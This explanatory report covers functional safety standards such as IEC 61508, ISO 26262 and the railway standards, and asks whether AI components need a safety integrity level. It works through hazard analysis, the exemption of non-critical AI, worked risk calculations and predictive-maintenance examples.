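# Does an AI System Need a Safety Integrity Level? Hazard Analysis and the Exclusion of Non-Critical AI

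## How a hazard analysis decides whether a control system needs a safety integrity level

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its control and protection systems responding correctly to their inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the current to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings guards against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it does not respond to an input. Both examples come from IEC (2004), a short guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes international standards for electrical technology. Its general standard on functional safety is IEC 61508. Standards for process plants and railways derive from it, and the car industry has a counterpart with a different grading scheme.

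IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). A level limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously and sets how rigorously its developers must work. Engineers first carry out a hazard and risk analysis, in which they list how the equipment could cause harm, estimate the risk and decide what protection it needs. They assign a level only where safety depends on a system working. Other systems can go without one, and the development methods and assessment that come with a level then don't apply to them.

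This sorting now has to deal with learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) asked whether AI needs a SIL. They pointed out that the analysis treats any controller as a black box. It examines what the equipment does when the controller misbehaves, so at this stage it makes no difference whether the box contains relays or a neural network.

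### From a machine to a level

IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The standard calls the machine the *equipment under control*, meaning the thing whose behaviour could cause harm. The hazard is a moving blade within reach of a hand. Before considering electronic protection, the analysts look for a way to remove the hazard altogether. IEC gives such means, above all safe design, priority over functional safety. If the maker could clean the blade with a water jet behind a sealed cover, that hazard would need no protective function and therefore no safety integrity level.

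If the cover has to open, something must stop the blade, and the analysts have to specify what and how fast. In the guide, they conclude that the brake must act before the cover rises more than 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. Stopping the blade in this way is the *safety function*, a function that must work to reduce a particular risk to a tolerable level. The cover switch, its circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty relays), the motor and the brake carry it out and together form the *safety-related system*.

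How sure the operator must be that the blade will stop depends on how severe the harm could be and how often someone is exposed to it. If the blade fails to stop, the operator could lose a hand or only be bruised, and the operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure call for a higher safety integrity level. IEC arrives at SIL 2 for this machine.

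The guide leaves out the arithmetic between those facts and that result. The arithmetic depends on *tolerable risk*, the combined frequency and severity of harm that people accept in a given setting. The engineering standards do not set this amount. IEC (2025), the second part of the current international railway standard IEC 62278, gives methods for deriving safety requirements but no targets, and it describes three criteria that a railway might adopt. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner reduces the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under GAME (from the French for "globally at least equivalent"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows new technology to add only a small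 fraction to it. The three criteria can give different answers for the same equipment, so a SIL, despite its numerical precision, depends on somebody's choice about how much harm is acceptable.

Suppose the owners of the blade machine will accept one serious hand injury in 500 years of use. Suppose too that the operator lifts the cover once a year and would lose a finger each time if the blade kept turning. The interlock may then fail on at most one lift in 500, a probability of 0.002 per *demand* (an event in which a protective system has to act).

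If the operator instead lifts the cover many times a day, a broken interlock will hurt someone at the next lift, probably within the hour. The rate of injury is then, in practice, the interlock's dangerous failure rate. That rate has to stay below one failure in 500 years, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at roughly 10,000 hours to the year.

Both results fall in the band for SIL 2. IEC 61508 expresses each level in two ways for exactly this reason, once for functions that seldom have to act and once for functions that act often or all the time:

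| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. "Low demand" commonly means no more than one demand a year, according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the railway industry. According to the note, the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because that is about the number of hours in a year, and a SIL quoted without its mode of demand is meaningless or potentially dangerous. European railway standards avoid this problem by keeping only the hourly column, partly because engineers can model any on-demand function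 as a continuous one. By contrast, the draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), defines low, high and continuous demand separately.

The same calculation can also put a function below SIL 1. If the owners of the once-a-year machine accepted an injury every five years, the interlock could fail on one lift in five, which is worse than the weakest performance SIL 1 allows. According to IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not apply where a single system can provide all the safety functions and the integrity they need is less than SIL 1. The interlock would therefore have no safety integrity level, although it would still prevent four injuries out of five.

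Abbott Risk Consulting observes that most industries outside the railways would find a protective system at SIL 4, the highest level, unacceptable. An owner whose process needs that much protection should redesign the process or abandon it.

### What a level obliges developers to do

A probability of failure per hour suits hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can estimate. Software, which does not wear out, fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call these systematic failures. Nobody can measure their rate in advance, so the standards address them by setting requirements for how people work.

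Each safety integrity level (SIL) comes with tables of development and checking techniques. In the railway tables, a technique can be mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at a given level, and developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended one. Even SIL 1 requires a quality system, documented and repeatable development, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour in all of these.

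Abbott Risk Consulting gives the example of a train's door controller, which must not release the doors or let the train pull away at the wrong moment, and which is specified to SIL 4. For the hardware, the engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, to show that random failures occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the embedded software, they show that they chose suitable techniques from the SIL 4 tables and that competent people applied them, but they don't give a failure rate.

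Testing could not replace the methods prescribed for each safety integrity level (SIL). To demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from experience, an operator would need to run the system for about 10¹⁰ hours, or about a million years, without a dangerous failure. An engineer can therefore use the band table to find which level's methods apply to a tolerable failure rate, but not to claim that a system built to that level achieves the rate. A SIL 2 system may perform as well as one would expect of SIL 4, and the guidance note warns that a SIL 4 system may perform like SIL 2.

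If one system carries out several safety functions with different levels, the requirements of the highest level apply to the whole system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. A complicated component of little importance can thus become subject to the requirements for a simple but vital one, so developers who want to leave a component without a level take care to keep it separate.

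### The automotive route

Car makers reach their grades without calculating a tolerable rate first. Their standard is *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which engineers know as ISO 26262. The analysts define the item under study, list the driving situations in which it could misbehave, and classify each resulting hazardous event. They then set a safety goal, a top-level requirement for avoiding the event. The classification has three inputs:

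- **Severity**: S1, light to moderate injuries; S2, severe or life-threatening injuries that people will probably survive; S3, life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain.
- **Exposure**: how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation where the misbehaviour would be dangerous, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- **Controllability**: how well the driver or others involved could avert the harm, from C1 (simple to control) through C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

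Classes S0, for no injuries, and C0, for events that people can control in general, lie outside the table. For everything else the three classes lead to one of the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), A to D with D the strictest, or to QM, for "quality management". Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, and Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, both reproduce the full grid:

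| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines the grade in the grid. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. Lohn's typical results include ASIL D for an airbag that fires for no reason, B for the loss of the brake lights, and A for the loss of both rear lights.

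A lane-keeping function, for example, uses a camera and a motor on the steering column to hold a car in its lane. The hazardous event is that the function steers the car towards the verge on a bend in a country road. Analysts might expect severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2), a medium probability that the car is on such a bend (E3), and a steering motor so strong that few drivers could overcome it in time (C3). These ratings add up to 8, so the event gets ASIL B.

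Now the designers limit the motor's force so that a driver with an ordinary grip can hold the car straight without effort. Severity and exposure stay the same, but controllability becomes C1, so the sum falls to 6 and the event is rated QM. If the analysts had judged C2 more accurate, the event would have been rated ASIL A. The lane-detection software may be identical in both cars, including its faults.

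Reducing exposure can also lower the rating. If the function works only where such bends are very rare, E3 becomes E1 and the event is again QM, even with the strong motor. Lohn describes both methods in general terms, with a human who can intervene and an operator who confines the vehicle to sunny, dry places instead of snowy ones. He also notes that human intervention becomes less effective as automation increases, since drivers who are not driving can help less, so some systems will move to higher grades.

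None of the three inputs measures how often the component fails, because the grade is a requirement placed on the component. Analysts derive it from what would happen if the component failed. A learned component with a high error rate and a simple program with a low one get the same grade if they do the same job in the same car.

### Results below the lowest level

When a hazard analysis assigns no SIL or ASIL, people often report that the component is "not safety-critical", a phrase that can describe several different findings.

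QM, the weakest of them, means that the developer's ordinary quality management is enough and that ISO 26262 requires no specific safety measures for that event. People can still be hurt. Half of the 36 combinations in the grid are QM, and three of those have severity S3, where people may die but the situation is rare, easy to control, or both. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, complain of a persistent belief that QM components are free of hazards, and part of their complaint concerns the scope of the standard. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, not a system's nominal performance, so a QM result has no bearing on a component that works exactly as built and still gives a wrong answer.

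Calling a system "not safety-related" means that analysts looked for safety requirements on it and found none. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2003), an older edition of the European standard for electronic railway signalling, required every signalling system to go through the hazard analysis, even those that everyone expected to be harmless, and a non-safety-related result remained open to revision. Abbott Risk Consulting similarly writes that functions nobody relies on to control risk have no SIL and no part in safety management.

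Railway engineers have a third result, *basic integrity*, which can include functions with some remaining relevance to safety, although this point has caused confusion. In the draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), which the European committee circulated in November 2024, the term covers both safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher and functions that are not safety-related. The first group consists of functions just below SIL 1. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one failure in eleven years of continuous running, which a railway can tolerate for some functions even though each failure could contribute to an accident.

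Under a note to the definition, the draft's basic integrity requirements apply only to safety-related functions. A function that is not safety-related can still get the label through the companion standard EN 50126-2, but the draft adds no requirements for it. The international railway standard of 2025 also has a clause of requirements for basic integrity and lists techniques for it in the same table as those for the SILs. A component with basic integrity may therefore have had light safety engineering or none, and only the analysis behind the label shows which.

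Before the railway standards adopted "basic integrity", they used "SIL 0" inconsistently. In EN 50128, the software standard, it was the lowest grade of safety, while in EN 50129 it marked functions with no safety relevance. Anyone who finds "SIL 0" in an older product's documentation has to check which meaning the manufacturer intended.

IEC and CENELEC's draft also define "safety function" differently. For IEC, it is any function that a system must perform to keep risk at an accepted level. In CENELEC's draft, it is a function whose *sole* purpose is to ensure safety, so all safety functions are safety-related, but some safety-related functions are not safety functions. For example, the ordinary braking that stops a train at a station is clearly safety-related, but it also has another purpose, so it is not a safety function in this narrower railway sense. An argument that an AI component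 "performs no safety function" may therefore be correct in the railway vocabulary and still leave open whether the component's failure could injure someone.

### The same software in two settings

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function in an application, so the railway guidance treats the common phrase "a SIL 2 controller" as bad practice. It is accurate to say instead that a product can perform a SIL 2 function in a specified application, when its users install, operate and maintain it correctly. Reusing a product in a new application is a known risk, because a difference between the two applications that looks trivial, or that nobody notices, can have considerable consequences for safety.

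The same applies to deciding that a system needs no level. Braband and Schäbe do not give a single answer for speech recognition or face recognition. For speech, it depends on what the system does with the result and whether there are safe backups. For faces, it depends on which functions a recognised face triggers. The same speech recogniser could be used to transcribe dictation in an office and to detect the word "stop" on a crane. In the office, a misheard word only needs correcting. On the crane, a misheard word can kill if the driver has no other way to halt the load, so the function needs a level. If the driver also has a separately wired stop button within reach, the analysts may decide that the button performs the safety function and the recogniser needs no level.

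Software that only advises people may also be safety-related or not. IEC's list of typical safety-related systems, which runs from emergency shutdown in chemical plants to fly-by-wire controls in aircraft, includes a decision support tool "where erroneous results affect safety". Abbott Risk Consulting's guidance note lists data analysis and decision support in railway control centres among the functions that are not safety-related. The two positions are compatible because railways have signalling interlocking, equipment that prevents controllers from setting conflicting routes. According to the note, this interlocking assures the safety of most control centre functions. The same tool can be safety-related where no such equipment prevents bad advice from causing harm.

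A finding that a component needs no level, called an *exclusion*, therefore holds only while its description of the setting is accurate. The crane maker excluded the speech recogniser because of the button. If a later model drops the button, the old analysis no longer covers the recogniser, even though its code has not changed.

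## The case for letting the ordinary hazard analysis exempt non-critical AI

The crane maker could use the ordinary hazard analysis to leave the speech recogniser without a safety integrity level, and needed no special rule for AI. Braband and Schäbe argue that the same analysis is enough for AI in general. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which builds trains and railway signalling, and Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses such equipment for safety.

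### The black-box argument

Analysts who treat the controller as a black box start from a wrong output and trace its effect through the equipment to anyone nearby. According to Braband and Schäbe, the safety integrity level depends mainly on the consequence of the failure and on whether other means can reduce the risk, both of which lie outside the controller.

For example, suppose the owners of a machine accept one injury in 1,000 years of running, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and one wrong output in 20 injures somebody. The controller may then give a wrong output at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which falls in the band for SIL 1. If a guard rail cuts injuries to one in 200 wrong outputs, the limit rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the function needs no SIL. The limit depends on the injury rate the owners accept and on the machine's surroundings, not on the controller's actual error rate.

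The technology matters once a function has a level, because somebody must then show that the controller meets it. Braband and Schäbe accept that the rules for showing this may differ for AI. By their argument, though, whether a function needs a level doesn't depend on whether a neural network performs it, even if the network is too new for the existing methods.

A system exempt from a safety integrity level may still have to meet a failure rate. In the guard rail example, the controller has no level, but the owners still need it to go about five years between wrong outputs. A simple circuit may manage that without special effort. A learned component that misreads one input in a thousand will not, and an analyst who writes "below SIL 1, no level needed" has implicitly assumed that it will. Braband and Schäbe avoid this problem with a stricter condition, exempting an AI system whose behaviour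 has no critical consequences, such as injuries to people. If no wrong output can injure anyone, it doesn't matter how often wrong outputs occur.

### Six applications

Braband and Schäbe give the result they would expect for six uses of AI, with a short reason for each:

| Use of AI | Level needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Depends | What the results are and what happens with them |
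| Assistance systems | Normally not | A human can always override the system |
| Speech recognition | Depends | Use of the result, and whether safe backups exist |
| Face recognition | Depends | Which functions the result activates |
| Nursing robots | Surely | They give medicine and carry patients |
| Autonomous driving | Yes | It can lead to accidents |

None of the reasons concerns how the system learned or how accurate it is. Data processing, speech recognition and face recognition are techniques, which have no consequences until someone connects them to something. A program that adds up a factory's electricity use for a monthly report can't hurt anyone, but a railway could use much the same program to work out how early a train must brake. A face recogniser might open a canteen turnstile or unlock a press guard for authorised staff.

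The other entries already specify a setting, so Braband and Schäbe can be more definite about them. If a nursing robot gives the wrong dose or drops a patient, the wrong output directly causes the injury. Assistance systems are exempt only because a human can step in, and "normally" allows for cases where the human can't do so in time.

These are expectations, not the results of worked analyses. Two years later, Braband and Schäbe (2022) repeated the list almost word for word for railway engineers in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*. They also named some likely railway uses: warning systems for drivers, energy-saving routing and predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail.

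### An exemption still requires an analysis

Braband and Schäbe require a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even for AI that seems harmless, either to determine the safety integrity level or to establish that none is necessary. They repeat this requirement in their conclusions. They also apply it to the other way of avoiding a full assessment of the AI, in which a simple conventional system with the necessary level checks the AI's decisions and blocks the dangerous ones.

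Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the same order of work, in which only the hazards that need risk reduction get target levels.

*Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) summarises a similar sequence in European railway law for the German operator Deutsche Bahn. Whoever proposes a significant change must work with a competent team to identify the foreseeable hazards and record them all in a hazard log. The team can leave a hazard without further treatment only if it can class the risk as broadly acceptable. Because the log includes the harmless cases too, a later engineer can see why the team thought them harmless and check whether the reason still holds.

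### The guidance for machinery

Machine builders have had similar guidance since 2021, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5). It covers how to apply ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, to machines that use machine learning, and gives examples with and without safety implications.

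One harmless example is a laser cutter that pushes finished parts out of a metal sheet. The parts come in almost endless shapes, and the machine has more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to remove them. If a part jams, the machine tries again in a different way, and the maker uses data from all machines of the type to improve the first attempt. Another example is a herbicide sprayer whose cameras tell crops from weeds, so each nozzle can give a plant only what it needs, while an ordinary sprayer treats the whole field alike. ISO also mentions a packaging robot that works out how to load pieces of random sizes on a pallet within a size or weight limit.

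In these cases, ISO compares the machine with the same machine without AI. If the AI adds no hazard and makes no existing hazard worse, the builder needs no additional safety measures. The laser cutter is dangerous, but guards keep people away from the cutting table whichever way the pins move, and the sprayer's filtered or pressurised cab protects the operator however much the nozzles release. Both machines would have these protections without AI. The guards also don't depend on anything the laser cutters learn, which explains why ISO isn't concerned that the cutters keep learning.

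ISO's example with safety implications is an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries goods around a factory. Without AI, it follows fixed routes that are mostly separated from people. In the example, an AI chooses the route and speed to make transport more efficient, so the vehicle drives through areas where people work. The hazard is still a collision, but the vehicle may go faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or enter a space without enough clearance. Because fences would block the more efficient routes, ISO relies on sensors that detect bystanders and slow, stop or redirect the vehicle, and on a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm.

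Loading pallets and choosing routes are both optimisation problems, and the software for them could be similar. But the AI that chooses the vehicle's routes has safety implications because no fence separates the vehicle from people.

ISO concludes that its existing method can deal completely with the risks that AI brings to machinery, as long as the manufacturer specifies the machine's intended use and the limits within which it acts. ISO's report does not cover the harder cases, which are AI designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and safety systems that themselves use AI, such as a learned sensor for detecting people.

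### The argument from proportion

Exempting non-critical AI also directs effort to where it prevents harm. Assessing a learned component takes a lot of work. According to Braband and Schäbe, the developer has to disclose the model to the assessor, an in-depth analysis of it is always required, and the work grows with the model's flexibility. In 2020 they knew of no complete published safety argument for an AI application, and in 2022 they still reported none. If every AI component had needed a safety integrity level at that time, a manufacturer could hardly have used machine learning to stack boxes behind a fence, where the requirement would have made nobody safer.

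*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a similar view of low-consequence uses. For example, it says that where a guard separates machinery from the people it could harm, the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision. It warns that this may not hold where the consequences are severe.

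Designers still reason this way. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how hydrogen spreads in a confined space. It gives operators additional information, while an independent shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. The designers nevertheless count the AI as part of the safety-related system because it improves the operators' awareness of the situation.

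Supporters of exemption can add that most industrial AI optimises a process, plans work or predicts maintenance. ISO's list of typical uses in machinery gives this some support, since it names quality control, process optimisation, condition monitoring and predictive maintenance. But ISO doesn't count how common each use is, and its headings describe the purpose of the AI without showing whether a failure could cause harm. The driverless truck, for instance, is also an example of process optimisation. Proportion justifies spending little effort on a component only after analysts have established that its failures are harmless.

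### Predictive maintenance

Whether a predictive maintenance model is safety-critical can depend heavily on the procedures around it. A railway might inspect the undersides of its trains after a fixed distance, then add a learned model that flags parts that seem damaged in camera images taken between inspections. A false alarm wastes an hour of a mechanic's time, and if the model misses a crack, the inspectors are as likely to find it as they were before the model was added.

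Suppose the inspectors find 95 of every 100 cracked parts and the model finds 90. If their misses are independent, only 1 cracked part in 200 gets past both, compared with 1 in 20 for the inspectors alone. Their misses may not be independent, since a crack that is hard to see may also be hard to photograph. But even if the model catches nothing that the inspectors miss, the railway is no worse off, as long as the inspectors work as carefully as they did without the model.

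Now the railway drops the inspections and relies on the model alone. The model misses one cracked part in ten, which is twice as many as the inspectors missed alone and, if the misses were independent, 20 times as many as the inspectors and the model missed together. No other safeguard prevents a missed crack from causing an accident. The model and its error rate have not changed, but the railway must now treat the model as safety-relevant, although it previously needed no safety integrity level.

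Deutsche Bahn's long-distance arm is working on a replacement of this kind in its ARGO project, which aims to automate part of the visual inspection of high-speed trains. A robot drives under the train and takes pictures, and software checks them for defects such as a torn electrical connection. Walter and Hegemann treat the system as safety-relevant. The railway software standard, EN 50716, covers signalling and on-board systems, and ARGO is neither. The safety department applies the standard anyway, reasoning that an inspection system is in effect a sensor that checks safety-relevant parts at fixed intervals. The standard's requirements depend on the safety integrity level, so the engineers must determine one first.

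Walter and Hegemann contrast ARGO with systems that only assist maintenance staff, including a Finnish scanner that looks for loose bolts and leaks, and a Swiss train that searches for rail defects. They write that these systems are not yet reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely.

To justify replacing the human inspector, the engineers plan a shadow experiment in which the machine and a human worker inspect the same trains, and they compare what each misses. This applies the GAME criterion, with the human inspector as the system already in service. The comparison is hard because researchers have little usable data on how often human inspectors miss defects. It is also unclear whether a defect that only the machine found may make up for one that only the human found, or whether such trade-offs are acceptable only between functions with the same safety integrity level.

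Aviation makes the same distinction. Meissner (2025), in *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation*, reports that airlines currently use condition monitoring only for non-critical tasks and to avoid unscheduled repairs, and that replacing scheduled preventive tasks requires certifiable systems. Aviation engineers call it "credit" when an operator may count monitoring towards a plane's airworthiness. SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, which SAE cancelled in April 2026, tied the integrity of such monitoring to what its failure could do to the aircraft. Under SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, the applicant and the regulator agree on the criticality.

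A railway has no such formal step if it only lengthens the interval between inspections because the model has performed well. The model then partly replaces the inspections, and this can happen through a timetable change, without anyone modifying the software or reopening its hazard analysis.

### Failures that the analysts did not list

The black-box argument assumes that analysts can say what the box might do wrong. They commonly do this with guidewords, which prompt them to consider each way an output could depart from what they intended. IET lists a typical set, including "none", "too much", "too late", "opposite" and "other than". For a valve controller, these cover most of what can happen, such as the valve staying shut, opening too far or opening late.

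The guidewords may still help analysts identify a learned component's wrong output but mislead them about when it will occur. IET gives the example of training images that show people of only one ethnicity, so that the system may fail to recognise others. Analysts who treat a person detector as a closed box would list "fails to detect a person" and might estimate that this happens occasionally and to anybody, when it could happen to the same worker every day. The chance that a wrong output injures somebody therefore depends partly on how the component learned, although it looked like a fact about the setting in the earlier arithmetic.

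IET therefore advises analysts to consider failures specific to AI, such as operating data drifting away from the training data, and to include a data scientist on the team. It also warns that interactions between parts can produce accident sequences that a formal analysis misses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that traditional hazard analysis succeeded with systems that mostly behave deterministically, pursue programmed objectives and fail when a component breaks. AI may not meet these conditions, and a system can be dangerous even when every part behaves as intended. The paper recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how controllers interact instead of looking only for broken parts.

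*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis suits software with learned components, especially early in development. It criticizes the system boundaries that analysts set in advance, which limit the risks they consider.

These objections apply most strongly to methods that trace accidents back to broken parts. Braband and Schäbe's argument starts with a wrong output, whatever its cause. It still depends on having the right list of wrong outputs and a realistic idea of when they will happen.

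### Assuming the worst output

Analysts can handle this difficulty without examining how the learned component works internally. They assume that it will at some point produce the most harmful output it physically can, at the worst moment, and check whether anyone would get hurt. If nobody would, the component needs no safety integrity level, whatever its training data or error rate. This holds even if it keeps learning in service, a case that Braband and Schäbe excluded from their 2022 article because they considered it far more complicated.

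The ordinary hazard analysis would exempt most of ISO's examples of harmless AI. The laser cutter's software could at worst move pins and suction cups wildly or repeat a failed attempt forever, which would damage metal behind a guard. The sprayer's software could open every nozzle, but farmers already spray whole fields this way, provided the nozzles can release no more than those of an ordinary sprayer.

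The packaging robot is a less clear case. At worst, it could build a stack that stays within the permitted size and weight but topples after a forklift has carried it out of the fenced area. Analysts who consider only the fenced area will miss this hazard, so they have to follow the pallet further and check whether something else, such as a wrapping machine, stabilizes the load.

This kind of analysis works when something other than the learned component limits the outputs. For example, a 500 kg truck has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and about 22 joules at 0.3 metres per second. If a separate limiter holds the truck to the lower speed, the analysts can take 0.3 metres per second as the worst case, though they still have to consider whether the truck could trap someone against a wall. If the truck is slow only because the AI learned to drive slowly, the worst case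 is whatever the motor can deliver. The analysts must also consider sequences of commands, because commands that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. They must include everything else the component can reach, such as a brake controller on the same network.

The method is much weaker when the output is advice in ordinary language. An assistant that answers a technician's questions can produce any instruction, including one to open a pipe still under pressure, and the worst case depends on what the technician will believe and do. A mechanical lock that keeps the pipe shut under pressure would protect against that instruction, but to exempt the assistant, analysts would have to find a similar protection for every dangerous thing it might suggest.

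Assuming the worst output is also pessimistic, because it ignores how rarely that output occurs. A lane-keeping system with a strong steering motor fails the test even if it almost never makes a mistake, since its worst output is to turn the wheel hard at motorway speed. Its developers can weaken the motor, as in the earlier example, or add a separate device that blocks dangerous commands. If they instead rely on such mistakes being rare, they need evidence about the learned component itself.

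## What a level would demand of a learned component

A developer whose learned component needs a safety integrity level has to produce the evidence that level requires. This is difficult, partly because of the techniques the standards list and partly because of the statistics of testing. Showing that the component needs no level avoids nearly all of these difficulties, so exclusion is attractive whether or not it is correct.

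### The row on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for designing software architecture. In the second edition (2010), row 5 of the table marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" (NR) at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. The next row, on systems that reconfigure themselves while running, has the same entries. A developer may still use a technique marked NR, but has to justify the choice to the assessor.

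Engineers disagree about how much this row covers. Braband and Schäbe read it narrowly, as advice against using AI to repair a control system after a fault, because the system would then become unpredictable. They argue that the row does not apply to AI that carries out the control task itself, since that AI is a feature of the system. Part 7 of the standard supports this reading. It describes the technique as AI that forecasts and corrects faults or assists with maintenance and supervision, using rules that might come directly from the specification. That resembles the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, whereas a network trained to find people in camera images does not correct faults or follow written rules.

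Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, read the row as general advice against AI from SIL 2 upwards and write that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They regret this because they think AI could save energy there, for example by controlling the heaters that keep railway points free of ice. They describe the standards for railways, process plants and machinery as just as rigid. The only exception they know of is the automotive standard, ISO 26262, which doesn't mention AI.

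The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it helps developers less than expected. According to Sovrano and Masetti, the entry exists because AI makes it harder to achieve certain properties, including correctness against the specification, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. Safety software needs these properties however row 5 is read, and they are hard to achieve with a trained network whether it corrects faults or steers a truck. IET similarly argues, without referring to the row, that AI development methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers can't show compliance in the usual way and have to find other safety arguments.

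On either reading, the advice against AI starts at SIL 2. A learned component at SIL 1 still needs everything else the standard requires at that level.

### The third edition

Sovrano and Masetti expected IEC 61508 to be revised or replaced by 2024. The second edition is still in force in October 2026, although its successor is close. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. It lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, and on Part 7.

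An item in the scope of the draft of Part 1 that IEC opened for comment in 2025 covers AI by "software technology classes", which come from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and rank software by how far established safety methods can cover it. The standard "does apply to software algorithms of software technology class I", and to class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The item does not mention class III. According to a note, engineers can apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any of the three classes. A class III network could therefore run on a computer with a SIL even though the draft provides no way for the network itself to get one.

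The matching item for Part 3 is less clear. IEC names classes II and III there in an incomplete sentence that leaves unclear whether the standard covers them. In the foreword to the same draft, IEC states that all requirements on AI are limited to the scope's references to external guidance. Taken literally, this would leave row 5 of Table A.2 without force, but the foreword's list of changes does not mention the row. The summary of the final text of Part 1 is consistent with this limit on AI requirements, since it cites one clause of the hazard analysis for human factors and another for security, but none for AI.

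The new edition thus replaces a disputed warning with a reference to TS 22440, which developers of class II components will have to follow. ISO and IEC were still writing TS 22440 in 2026. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples of application, and the comment period on a committee draft of that part closed on 11 April.

### Machine learning in the railway software standard

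EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in Table A.3, its table of architecture techniques. For basic integrity, the category below SIL 1, the entry is a dash, meaning the standard recommends neither for nor against it. The provisions for the integrity levels are evidently stricter. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page with the plan for an amendment and part of its draft text, says the drafters left these provisions unchanged because standards for verifying machine learning are still too immature to admit it with "less restrictive provisions".

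CENELEC's railway committee circulated the draft amendment in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June, and the catalogue lists publication for April 2027. The drafters want to clear up misunderstandings without changing any technical requirement. They plan to acknowledge explicitly the potential of AI in non-safety-critical areas, with examples, to complement the dash for basic integrity. They also make clear that Table A.3 concerns the architecture of software that runs in service, and does not directly apply to tools that help engineers write code or tests, even if those tools use AI. In the machine learning row, the draft changes only a cross-reference.

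The draft also describes what a developer would face above basic integrity. A learned component consists of a model with undetermined parameters, an algorithm that adjusts them to the training data, and a platform that runs the result. The model and the algorithm start as ordinary programs, and if the function has a SIL, developers must write both to the standard's requirements for it. The platform is likely to need the same treatment. None of this covers the behaviour that comes out of training, and for that the drafters list four problems which neither existing techniques nor those under development are sure to solve:

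- **Training data.** The data must include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that an unrepresented situation will occur in service.
- **Verification.** Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so testers don't know how much of it their tests have covered. They also can't make up for this with static analysis, the examination of code without running it.
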